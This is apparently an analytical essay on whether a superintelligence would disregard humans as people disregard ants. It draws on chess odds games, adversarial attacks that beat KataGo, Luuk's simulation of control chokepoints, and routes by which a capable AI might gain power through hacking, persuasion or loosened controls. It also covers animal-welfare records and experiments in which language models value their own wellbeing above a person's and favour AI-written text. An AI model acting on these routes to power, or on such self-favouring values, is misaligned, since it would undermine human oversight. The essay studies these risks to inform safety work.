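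Leela became so good at playing with a piece missing through special training, not raw calculating power. Navara beat it easily, but Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to it nine months later. In between, the developers had replaced its ordinary neural network with one trained specially for these games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) credits that network with the result against Lenderman.

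Calculating further ahead can even make Leela play worse in odds games. In a forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) explained that when Leela searches deeper, it evaluates its position as hopeless. It then picks the move that would delay defeat longest against a nearly perfect opponent, rather than one that a human might answer badly. His team therefore limited the search to about 20,000 positions per move when Leela played without a knight, and 800 when it played without a queen. Uri Blass objected in the same discussion that the fault was in the search, which ought to estimate how likely the opponent is to play each reply. Kaufman agreed, but said that nobody had yet found a better method for odds games. A superintelligence that understood human mistakes wouldn't need to limit its search in this way, so Leela's results probably understate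 how large a handicap greater ability can overcome.

In chess, even the strongest program can't win with only its king, because a king can't give checkmate. In a conflict with a machine, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Chess can't show whether that advantage would be more like having an extra queen or like playing against a bare king.

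### Games that more intelligence can't win

A superintelligence would draw every game of noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old, because the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and perfect play is simple enough for a child to learn. Once a player makes no mistakes, more intelligence can't improve their result against an opponent who also makes none.

Randomness can also protect the weaker side. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who rolls a die to choose each move will do as well on average as any opponent, because there is no pattern to work out. Two people can similarly protect a message by encrypting it with a random key as long as the message, if they keep the key secret and use it only once. To anyone without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so no amount of thought can show which one they sent.

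A player who starts chess without a queen should lose against perfect play. The chess engine Leela still wins from there against people because they make mistakes, and chess gives them many chances to do so. The gap in ability therefore matters most where the weaker side can go wrong without noticing, which is much more likely in business, diplomacy and war than in noughts and crosses.

A clever opponent can also look for advantages outside the game, such as paying the child to lose or stealing the encryption key. The mathematics guarantees only that nobody can read the message without the key, and the people who keep the key can still make mistakes.

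### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, a weak player can beat a superhuman program almost every time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders that a human player would be unlikely to make.

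The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, also learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without a computer's help.

These results don't fit on a single scale of ability. The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 600 points above KataGo's, which is already far above every human's. Yet amateurs beat the attacker, so the three form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Elo ratings predict results well when players have similar strengths and weaknesses, but we can't assume a machine shares ours, because AI abilities are so uneven.

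The weakness has been hard to remove. In the original experiments, training KataGo to defend against the attack didn't fix it. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three more thorough repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first trained KataGo on hand-made positions that showed the weakness, the second repeated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three repaired systems, in that order. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

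So a system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness, and fixing one form of that weakness may leave other forms exploitable. Still, people shouldn't count on beating a superintelligence this way. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could lose any number of games without consequence. KataGo also doesn't learn from one game to the next, whereas a more general mind that had lost fourteen times in the same way would probably look for the cause. The best time to look for such weaknesses is before giving a machine any power, while people can still experiment on copies of it.

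### A simulation of scientific search

Games have fixed rules, but much of what an engineer can do to ants depends on discoveries. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how much faster a more intelligent agent would make them. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, represents science as a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. An agent tests one at a time. With probability b, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

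b + (1 − b)r

Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is productive (r = 0.1). An agent with b = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and an agent with b = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer. If one in 100 is productive, the first agent is about 8.3 times as fast, and as r approaches zero the ratio approaches 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which it can't exceed however difficult the science is.

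The full simulation is more complicated. Agents can't test some hypotheses until they have confirmed others, and the pool changes as they work through it. Luuk ran it 100 times in each of six situations, for agents at five levels of intelligence. A test takes one unit of time in digital research, such as looking for flaws in software, and 100 units in physical research. In two of the situations he added "chokepoints", where the agent has to wait for somebody's permission. The average times to make every available discovery were:

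| Situation | Time at b = 0.1 | Time at b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most facts known, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical research with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

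Luuk infers that people who expect a machine to take over very quickly face a dilemma. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many dead ends to avoid, but in the physical world every remaining test still takes time. The agent with b = 0.9 needs 979 units for physical research, and even a perfect one needs 902. This resembles Amdahl's point about the parts of a project that don't speed up. Luuk accepts that digital research is an exception, because a machine can run digital tests quickly.

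The ceiling of 9 follows from how Luuk defined intelligence and can be calculated without running a simulation. Since b is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with b = 0.1. If the weaker agent had b = 0.0009 and the stronger one 0.9, the ceiling would be 1,000. Luuk tested that pair too, and the stronger agent did physical research 82 times as fast. He calls the agent with b = 0.1 "regular", but nothing in the model shows that human scientists are at 0.1 rather than 0.0009, so we can't use it to work out how far a superintelligence could outpace them.

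The model also leaves out the kind of superiority that the ant comparison is usually about, which is the ability to do things that ants could never do however long they had, such as building a dam. Luuk reports that all the agents eventually confirm roughly the same number of hypotheses and reach about the same level. More intelligent agents only get there sooner, because all the agents work from the same list of hypotheses.

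The intelligent agent in Luuk's simulation also can't redesign its slow experiments, though Amodei expects a clever machine to do so. Luuk replies that a new method would itself need testing, but concedes that his simulation leaves out the time the method could save afterwards.

The chokepoints are the more useful part of the results, though Luuk slightly overstates their effect when he says that they slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In digital research, they made the agent with b = 0.9 take 4.9 times as long and the regular one only 1.6 times as long. But the faster agent lost less time, 41 units compared with 56, and still finished first by a wide margin. The simulation illustrates that a mandatory delay can take up most of a very fast agent's time if the agent can't get round it, as it never can in the model.

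### Capability and power

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that warnings about superintelligence confuse what a system can do when given a task (capability) with its ability to change the world around it (power). In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and argue that humans owe their power to tools and technology rather than to raw intelligence.

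*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to become far more capable and recommends concentrating on stopping that capability from turning into power. It recommends controls such as monitoring, auditing, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions its task requires. Many people who fear superintelligence think such controls would fail against a capable enough machine, so they hope instead to give it the right goals.

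Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They criticize the belief that superintelligence would be all-powerful and would sweep away the organizational, legal and social obstacles in its path. They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. They don't treat the obstacles as permanent, however. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether society could test drugs faster.

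Luuk makes a similar distinction with a formula. He gives intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each a score from 0 to 1, and writes an agent's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C

Control here means everything the agent has the access and permission to do. If C is zero, the total is zero, however intelligent the agent is. If C is high, even a fool can do enormous damage, and Luuk points to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state. But the conclusion is partly built into the formula. With K and C both at 1, raising intelligence from zero to the maximum raises the total only from 2 to 3. Luuk says he means the formula as a way to keep track of the different routes to power, not as a measured law.

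The main reply to this is that a capable agent can acquire power, so in the formula, intelligence can raise C. A machine with maximum intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.01 has a total of 0.03. If it can use its intelligence to raise control to 1, its total rises a hundredfold, to 3. Bostrom's 2014 book lists several abilities that a superintelligence could use to gain power, including hacking, persuading people and making money. Leela gains power on a small scale. It begins without a queen, but it wins its opponent's pieces by playing better, and it can get a new queen by moving a pawn across the board.

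Luuk considers a stronger version of this reply, that every complex system has a flaw that leads to full control and a superintelligence will find it. He admits that if this were true, restricting the machine would be futile and only its goals could protect us. But he doesn't think it follows from superintelligence alone. The machine would have to find the flaw, have the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how people had built the system. Persuasion is also limited if no single person can give the machine what it needs, as when a safe requires two keys held by different people.

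This argument seems right for well-designed systems, and engineers can apply it. Some safeguards can be almost as simple as noughts and crosses, which leaves the people operating them few chances to make mistakes. But the machine can choose which system to attack, and it could pick one that is poorly designed. The Go experiments also give defenders reason for caution, because KataGo's developers knew about a weakness and had good reason to fix it, yet new attackers kept finding ways to beat the program.

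A machine might also not need to take power, because people have reasons to give it power. Luuk acknowledges that companies are under commercial pressure to give AI systems wide permissions and to remove approval steps that slow them down. A bank that makes its AI wait for two managers to sign will lose business to one that doesn't. The more capable the machine is, the more a company loses by making it wait, so a wider gap in ability makes people more likely to give up the controls that were supposed to stop a capable machine from gaining power.

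## The record: how humans treat ants and other animals

Hawking's engineer floods an anthill, and the television presenter poisons the ants in her kitchen. Both examples are realistic, but they involve killing a few ants or destroying a single nest. Ants as a group are thriving, even though people control the planet.

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combines 489 field studies and estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all people.

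The estimate of 20 quadrillion ants starts from counts in many countries, where researchers collected the dead leaves from a square metre of ground and counted the ants in them. Scaling these counts up for each type of habitat gives 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. The other 17 quadrillion live in trees, for which only 24 studies were usable, or were in their nests during the counts. The margin of error is about 5 quadrillion either way, and the true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out ants that live underground and those in northern forests. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) puts the dry mass of insects, mites and similar creatures in the soil at 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about 10%. About half of dry mass is carbon, so these ants contain roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon, close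 to the other figure.

### Useful ants and expensive ants

Farmers have long used ants to control pests. A Chinese text traditionally dated to AD 304 describes markets that sold nests of weaver ants, which growers hung in their citrus trees to protect the fruit from other insects. Growers later laid bamboo poles between the trees so the ants could cross.

Anjos, Tena and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of ants on pest control*, pooled the results of many experiments on how well ants control pests. According to *The functional role of ants in no‐till cropping systems*, a 2026 paper on farming without ploughing, they found that ants reduce the numbers of most pests, reduce crop damage and improve yields. The exceptions are pests such as aphids, which produce honeydew, a sugary liquid that ants drink. Ants often guard these insects. Leafcutter ants are themselves pests because they strip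 crops of their leaves. In a 2015 field experiment on coffee farms, reported in *A Keystone Ant Species Provides Robust Biological Control*, ants could still control a beetle that bores into the berries as the beetles became more numerous.

Ants also carry seeds and can dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year, which makes more nutrients available to plants. Grace had to imagine a way to trade with ants for their work, but we already get a lot of it without giving anything in return. The ants don't know they are helping, and most of the people who benefit don't realize it. So ants do have something we need, but a person pouring boiling water on a nest is unlikely to know that.

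Other ants do great damage, mostly after people accidentally carry them to new countries. In 2022 Elena Angulo and colleagues added up the published costs of 12 invasive ant species since 1930 and got about US$52 billion, of which only $11 billion had already been lost and the rest was predicted. *Massive yet grossly underestimated global costs of invasive insects* (2016) gives a minimum of $70 billion a year for all invasive insects.

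### Twenty-five years against the fire ant

The red imported fire ant, a South American species two to eight millimetres long, causes much of that cost. It swarms over anyone who disturbs its nest, and its sting burns for up to an hour and occasionally kills. In 1957 the United States began trying to get rid of it, first by spraying two powerful insecticides over large areas and later by dropping poisoned bait from aircraft. The ant expert Edward O. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology". The poisons killed wildlife and built up in the food chain, and the ants kept spreading.

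Australia found fire ants in Brisbane in 2001 and has been trying to eradicate them since. The Department of Agriculture's *Red imported fire ants in Australia* reports that governments had put in more than A$1.2 billion by October 2024, which seems to include money promised up to 2027. The programme is the country's largest eradication effort ever, in both money and time.

The 2024 report of the Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee describes how the work is done. Helicopters and people on foot scatter bait over every suitable property within 10 kilometres of a known nest, whether or not anyone has seen ants there. Worker ants carry the bait back to the nest. One kind of bait kills the colony within four weeks. Another sterilises the queen, so the colony dies out over three or four months as its workers die. The full treatment takes up to six rounds over two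 years, and then teams with sniffer dogs and aerial cameras search for survivors for another five years.

This works on small infestations. Australia has eradicated seven, including one at the Port of Brisbane with 470 known colonies. But the main infestation, around Brisbane, kept growing. A colony can have 400,000 workers, and a young queen may fly as far as 30 kilometres before founding a new nest. *Australia is finally beating fire ants* (Pianta, 2026) says that the infested area grew from about 600,000 to 850,000 hectares while governments delayed paying for a bigger effort. AAP's *Fatal flaws grim warnings about fire ant program* reports that former staff told senators in 2024 that Australia had never been further from eradication.

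GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) reports that success still appeared feasible for Australia's fire ant eradication program, but that the program had significant problems. In the 2024–25 financial year, teams treated 577,289 hectares, 71% of their target, but spent slightly more than the budget for the whole target. The review's scope did not include judging whether eradication is technically possible.

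The news since then has been mixed. Queensland Government's *Queensland further extinguishing fire ant numbers* (2026) reported in July that numbers had fallen by an average of 86% in some of the worst areas. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a minister's press release, much of which is spent blaming the previous government. Pianta, who campaigns for more funding, wrote in August that teams had finally begun to treat the core of the infestation. In October people found a nest in the Sydney suburb of Enfield, and in November they found another in nearby Auburn. According to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026), the Auburn ants may have been there for a year, probably came from a different source, and include a colony with several queens, a kind that spreads faster and is harder to destroy. The official aim is to eradicate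 fire ants by 2032.

The spending has helped contain the ants. The Australian Government said in 2023 that without the programme, they would probably have spread as far south as Canberra. *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households* (Watson and Campbell, 2026) estimates that if fire ants spread across the whole country, they would cost households A$1.08 billion and kill 33 people every year. But after 25 years, one of the richest countries in the world still hasn't removed this one species, although it can plan, use aircraft and make poisons, and the ants don't know that anyone is trying to remove them.

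### What carries over to people

The survival of fire ants should give us little comfort, because it depends mainly on traits we don't share. They are small, they live underground, and a few missed colonies can soon replace thousands. People are large and warm, live in cities that are visible from space, and usually have one child at a time, who takes well over a decade to grow up. In these ways we are more like Steller's sea cow, a slow-breeding relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes. European sailors first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last one by about 1768. But only a couple of thousand sea cows were left when the sailors found them, all around two islands, whereas there are eight billion of us across every continent, and we would notice what was happening. Those advantages would help less if a superintelligence targeted something we all need, such as food,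 instead of hunting us one by one.

People's concern for things other than ants also protects the ants. Before a helicopter drops bait, staff check the land for crops, livestock and water, and the pilot moves away if horses or cattle become distressed. Residents don't want poison in their gardens, and the American campaign ended partly because it harmed other animals. Australians could probably kill every fire ant in south-east Queensland if they were willing to sterilise the soil. A machine indifferent to people might not care about anything living near them either, and would then have no reason to be so careful.

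Another fact about ants seems more likely to carry over. We can rely on them to turn the soil without ever thinking about them. A superintelligence that gave no weight to people's interests might likewise rely on people for a time. This would protect them only if the machine knew about this reliance or left them alone by default. It would presumably know much more about what it depended on than the average gardener does.

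The other is that creatures that are negligible individually may not be negligible together. A single fire ant matters little, but fire ants have led governments to spend more than a billion dollars, set up taskforces and restrict the movement of hay. Governments have paid close attention to these ants for 25 years, even though ants in the comparison are supposed to be beneath notice. The attention hasn't helped the ants, because all of it has gone into killing them.

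People also protect some ants on purpose. In Germany it is illegal to damage the nests of mound-building wood ants, which are useful predators in forests, so an engineer building a reservoir could not legally flood a nest without moving it first. When a nest is in the way of construction, trained volunteers dig it up, queens included, and move it to another wood.

### Gorillas

Ants are very different from us, so writers on AI often use gorillas instead. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than we are, but what happens to them now depends on what we do.

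What we do varies a great deal from one forest to another:

| Gorillas | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorillas | 360,000 in 2013 | Falling by about 2.7% a year |
| Grauer's gorillas, eastern Congo | 6,800 in 2021 | Down from about 17,000 in 1995 |
| Mountain gorillas | 1,063 in 2018 | Rising |

A population that falls by 2.7% a year halves in about 25 years. Western gorillas are declining mainly because of hunting, the Ebola virus and the loss of forest. Grauer's gorillas live where militias and miners have hunted for meat through decades of war. Few of these people dislike gorillas, and some hunt because they are hungry.

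A 1981 survey counted only 254 mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes, one of the two places where they live, and many people expected them to be extinct by the end of the century. By 2016 there were 604. Guards now follow many of the groups every day, vets treat the animals for injuries from snares, and in Rwanda a tourist pays $1,500 to spend an hour with them. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups that had this daily protection with groups in the same mountains that had only ordinary park patrols. Over about four decades, the groups with daily protection had grown by about 4% a year, while the others had shrunk slightly.

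All these gorillas are about equally intelligent, so the gap between them and us can't explain why some are recovering and others are disappearing. Our intelligence lets us decide what happens to them, but the outcome has depended on war, money and whether enough people cared. Concern has had limits even for the mountain gorillas. There are just over a thousand of them because farms cover nearly all the land around their two forests, and nobody is proposing to give that land back.

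Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison makes listeners picture humans as helpless without showing which abilities would let a machine put us in that position. Bostrom said on American radio in 2015 that intelligence explains our power over other animals, so machines that exceeded our intelligence could be very powerful relative to us. Brock replies that anyone making this argument has to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. He also distinguishes being better at a task from being generally smarter, and both of these from pursuing a future of one's own.

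This is a fair complaint about how people use the comparison. People took control of gorillas' forests with guns, chainsaws and roads, which they owe more to cumulative culture than to clever individuals. So the example doesn't show that a high score on a reasoning test would be enough for a machine to take control from us. But being unable to list all the abilities that matter doesn't make us safe, just as it didn't protect gorillas. A machine that could do everything people do, including research and organising others, would have whichever abilities gave people control over gorillas.

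Brock also points out that software can select actions that lead to an outcome without caring about it. That is true, but it would do little to protect us, since a virus that feels nothing has killed thousands of gorillas. A better reason to doubt the comparison, from Carlsmith, is that apes did nothing to steer human evolution, while people are building the machines.

### The animals that people want

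If being useful to a more powerful species were good for an animal, cattle would be among the luckiest on Earth. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's mammals:

| Mammals | Total weight in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 |
| People | 390 |
| Livestock and pets | 630 |

Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes, some 20 times as much as all wild land mammals combined, from elephants to mice. Pet and stray dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The figures for wild species are uncertain because nobody has counted most of them, but they would have to be enormously wrong for wild land mammals to outweigh cattle.

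Wild mammals are rare mostly because people took the land they lived on, which is the kind of harm Hawking had in mind. Livestock are common because people want them, but although we need them more than wild mammals, they aren't obviously better off. A cow in a good pasture may live well, but many farm animals spend their short lives indoors without room to walk.

### Pigs and dogs

Comparing how we treat pigs and dogs is the best natural test of whether we treat animals according to their intelligence. Farmers slaughter about 1.5 billion pigs a year, while people in the same countries buy their dogs birthday presents and pay for their dogs' operations.

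The evidence doesn't suggest that dogs are clever enough to justify treating them better than pigs. In 2021 Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen reported that four pigs had learned to use their snouts to move a joystick and steer a cursor onto a target on a screen. They did much better than chance, though not as well as monkeys, which have hands and better eyesight. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys. It isn't clear how to compare these feats, for the same reason that it is hard to rank people and machines on a single scale.

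One experiment gives a clue to what humans respond to in other animals. Paula Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2021) gave pet pigs and pet dogs food in a box that they could open, with a person standing nearby. The pigs tended to open the box faster, while the dogs paid more attention to the person. Pigs are descended from animals that people kept to eat, while dogs are descended from animals that people kept because they were good company or good helpers, and thousands of years of breeding have made dogs very good at getting us to like them.

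Even dogs have no general protection. South Korean farmers were raising around half a million dogs for meat when the country's parliament voted in January 2024 to ban the trade from 2027. The farmed dogs had always been as intelligent as pet dogs, but the law changed as more South Koreans kept dogs as pets and no longer wanted to eat them.

So how well humans treat animals doesn't depend very closely on the animals' intelligence, but intelligence isn't necessarily irrelevant. Great apes have benefited from it most. The European Union has banned nearly all experiments on them since 2010 while allowing experiments on monkeys, and the United States government stopped funding invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015. Campaigners for these changes emphasized how clever apes are and how similar they are to us.

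### How people rank animals

Psychologists have tried to separate these influences by asking people to choose. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people (adults and children aged five to nine) whom they would save from two sinking boats. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children often saved several dogs rather than one person, and many thought a single dog was worth as much as a single person. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one person.

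Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society to value humans so far above animals. Children may also differ from adults in other ways. They might not have thought about the drowning person's family, for example, and what people say about an imaginary boat is a weak guide to what they would do. But the intelligence gap between a young child and a pig is not a hundred times smaller than the gap between an adult and a pig, so the size of the gap can't explain why answers change between the ages of nine and thirty.

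Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) directly tested how intelligence affects the priority people give to humans and animals, in six studies with 2,217 participants. They described animals whose mental abilities were equal to those of certain humans, or more advanced, and asked which should get priority. Most participants still chose the humans. When everything else was the same, participants did give more weight to the individual with greater mental abilities, but they gave more weight to being human than to intelligence.

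Many of the participants also thought that every creature should put its own species first. This principle benefits whichever species is in charge. If a superintelligence adopted it, it would put machines first, and we could hardly object that the principle was alien to us.

People also disregard an animal's intelligence when it is inconvenient. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan (2016) told participants that a pig, a tapir or an invented alien animal was either clever or not. Participants thought the tapir or the alien animal deserved better treatment if they heard it was clever, but hearing that pigs were clever made no difference. The likely explanation is that participants ate pork but not tapir, and gave less weight to intelligence in an animal they ate.

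### Which animals the law covers

Animal welfare laws reflect the same mixture of concern and convenience. In the United States, the federal Animal Welfare Act covers a pig in a medical laboratory but not a pig raised for food. It also excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are the great majority of the mammals in American laboratories. A separate law requires slaughterhouses to stun pigs and cattle before killing them, but the government doesn't apply it to chickens, which Americans kill in far larger numbers.

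Britain went further with its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022, which set up a committee to advise whether government policies take proper account of animals' feelings. The bill at first covered only vertebrates. The government then asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team reviewed more than 300 studies and found strong evidence of feeling in octopuses and reasonable evidence in crabs, and Parliament added both groups. The protection is weak, since ministers have to respond to the committee but don't have to follow its advice, and restaurants may still boil lobsters alive.

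Insects are not in that Act, and welfare laws elsewhere almost never mention them. German law protects wood ants' nests and populations to conserve the species, not to prevent individual ants from suffering. This may change. In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed a declaration in New York that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects have conscious experiences. For now, an Australian who injects insecticide into a fire ant nest has to consider the safety of people, pets and native wildlife, but has no legal duty to consider the ants' welfare.

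The British example is still encouraging in that crabs got into the Act because a few people read the studies and changed their minds, even though crabs can't campaign for themselves and almost nobody finds them lovable. Moral realists hope a superintelligence would do something similar, though the British change was very small and required little sacrifice from anyone.

### One species, many animals

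A wide gap in intelligence does not always bring indifference. People guard mountain gorillas, move wood ants out of the way of bulldozers and spend their savings on dogs. Eden's weaker claim, that indifference grows as the gap widens, fits the record somewhat better. Ants get less concern than crabs, and crabs less than apes. But pigs get far less concern than their intelligence would predict, and the ordering matches similarity to humans about as well as it matches intelligence.

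The record can't be turned into odds that a superintelligence would protect us. Even if people protected one species in ten that got in their way, we couldn't infer a one in ten chance for ourselves, because however many animals we count, we have looked at only one kind of powerful mind. The cases aren't independent either. Dogs, gorillas and crabs all benefited from the same human ability to sympathise, which evolved in a social animal that raises helpless young. We couldn't use their treatment to predict the behaviour of a machine that lacked this ability, or use our treatment of pigs to predict the behaviour of one that had a stronger version of it.

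The worst parts of the record also depend on human traits, such as a taste for meat and a disgust at spiders. A machine would have neither motive, but it could have others that we would like even less. Since its motives would come from training rather than evolution, we would need to study what training produces to find out what they are. Current AI models learn first from human writing, which includes both pork recipes and petitions against cages, and we can't predict from the record which of these will shape a model's values.

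## Experiments: how current AI models weigh human interests

AI models already outperform people at many tasks, so researchers can look for signs in them of the indifference that the ant comparison predicts. One simple test is to offer a model two outcomes, such as preventing a death and receiving a sum of money, and see which it picks. A model that gave people no weight would be as likely to choose a stranger's death as the stranger's survival if everything else were equal.

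### Putting a price on lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, choosing the values that best fitted the answers. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

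P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

To find out how many lives of one kind a model would trade for another, they fitted a curve to its choices between different numbers N of each:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

By this method, one Japanese life counted about as much as ten American lives in GPT-4o's choices. The model's own wellbeing also counted for more than a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs counted for more than that of some people.

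These results are unpleasant, but every life counted for something, so they don't show indifference. An exchange rate of ten to one can also come from quite a weak preference. On the logarithmic curve, ten lives are worth only 2.3a more than one. Suppose a is 0.2 and the spreads make the denominator of the first formula equal to 1. A model that picked one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time would then have an exchange rate of ten to one. If a were 1, the model would have to pick the Japanese life 99% of the time to get the same rate.

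Critics soon found that the rates depended on how they asked. Rewording the question made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker. When they let it answer that neither outcome was better, it consistently valued human lives equally. Letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to one to one.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked about every pair of 50 outcomes in five contexts. In one context the model got only the question, and in the others it made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96). But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts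 was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to one human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. We therefore can't say how much this model values an AI's interests relative to a human life without specifying what it was writing.

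The models' preference for saving lives over receiving money is much more stable, which is evidence against indifference to humans. However, the models learned from human writing, in which almost everyone says that lives matter more than money. They might have learned to give that answer without acquiring any concern that would affect what they do.

### Working for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect how well models work. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or religions, or adopting different policies. The resulting rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition.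 If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. They were also no better than entries written with no prize. Entries written after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without one, so the models were capable of better work.

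People might behave similarly. Somebody who would save a French stranger before a Belgian one, if forced to choose, probably wouldn't write a better essay to save the French one. But most people would surely try harder if winning saved a life than if it saved nobody. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may not treat the outcomes they prefer as goals.

Prizes did make a difference when winning would pay for something harmful. In those cases, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no prize. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. The models' conduct therefore seems to have depended on what developers had trained for, but not on the rankings inferred from the models' answers.

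### Do models side with other AIs?

Models that favoured other machines could harm people without being indifferent to them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own descriptions of the same items. The same five models then acted as assistants and recommended one of two versions, without being told who had written them. Human judges made the same choice for the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-4's, the results were:

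| Item | Models chose the AI's version | People chose the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is large enough that, if shoppers let AI assistants choose for them, a seller who writes their own advertisements could lose business to one who pays for a model to write them. The comparison with people is rough, though, because the study had only 13 human judges. For film summaries written by the weaker GPT-3.5, models and people chose the AI's version about equally often.

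After critics published a response, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts had typically written the human descriptions of the products and papers. The models were therefore probably not just passing over amateur writing.

If the models were loyal to their own kind, we might expect each to be most loyal to itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this in the original data, using nearly 22,000 choices. He split the share of cases in which model j chose text by model i into four parts:

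share = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + γ

Here μ is the overall average, a<sub>i</sub> is how attractive model i's writing is to all the models, and b<sub>j</sub> is how strongly model j prefers AI writing in general. γ applies only when a model judges its own text. Its estimated value was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points. So the models seem to prefer a similar style of writing, and these data don't suggest that they recognise and favour their own work.

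The result may differ for job applications. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study in which models preferred CVs they had written over those written by humans or other models. In the study, this bias ranged from 68% to 88% for the main models, even when the content was equally good.

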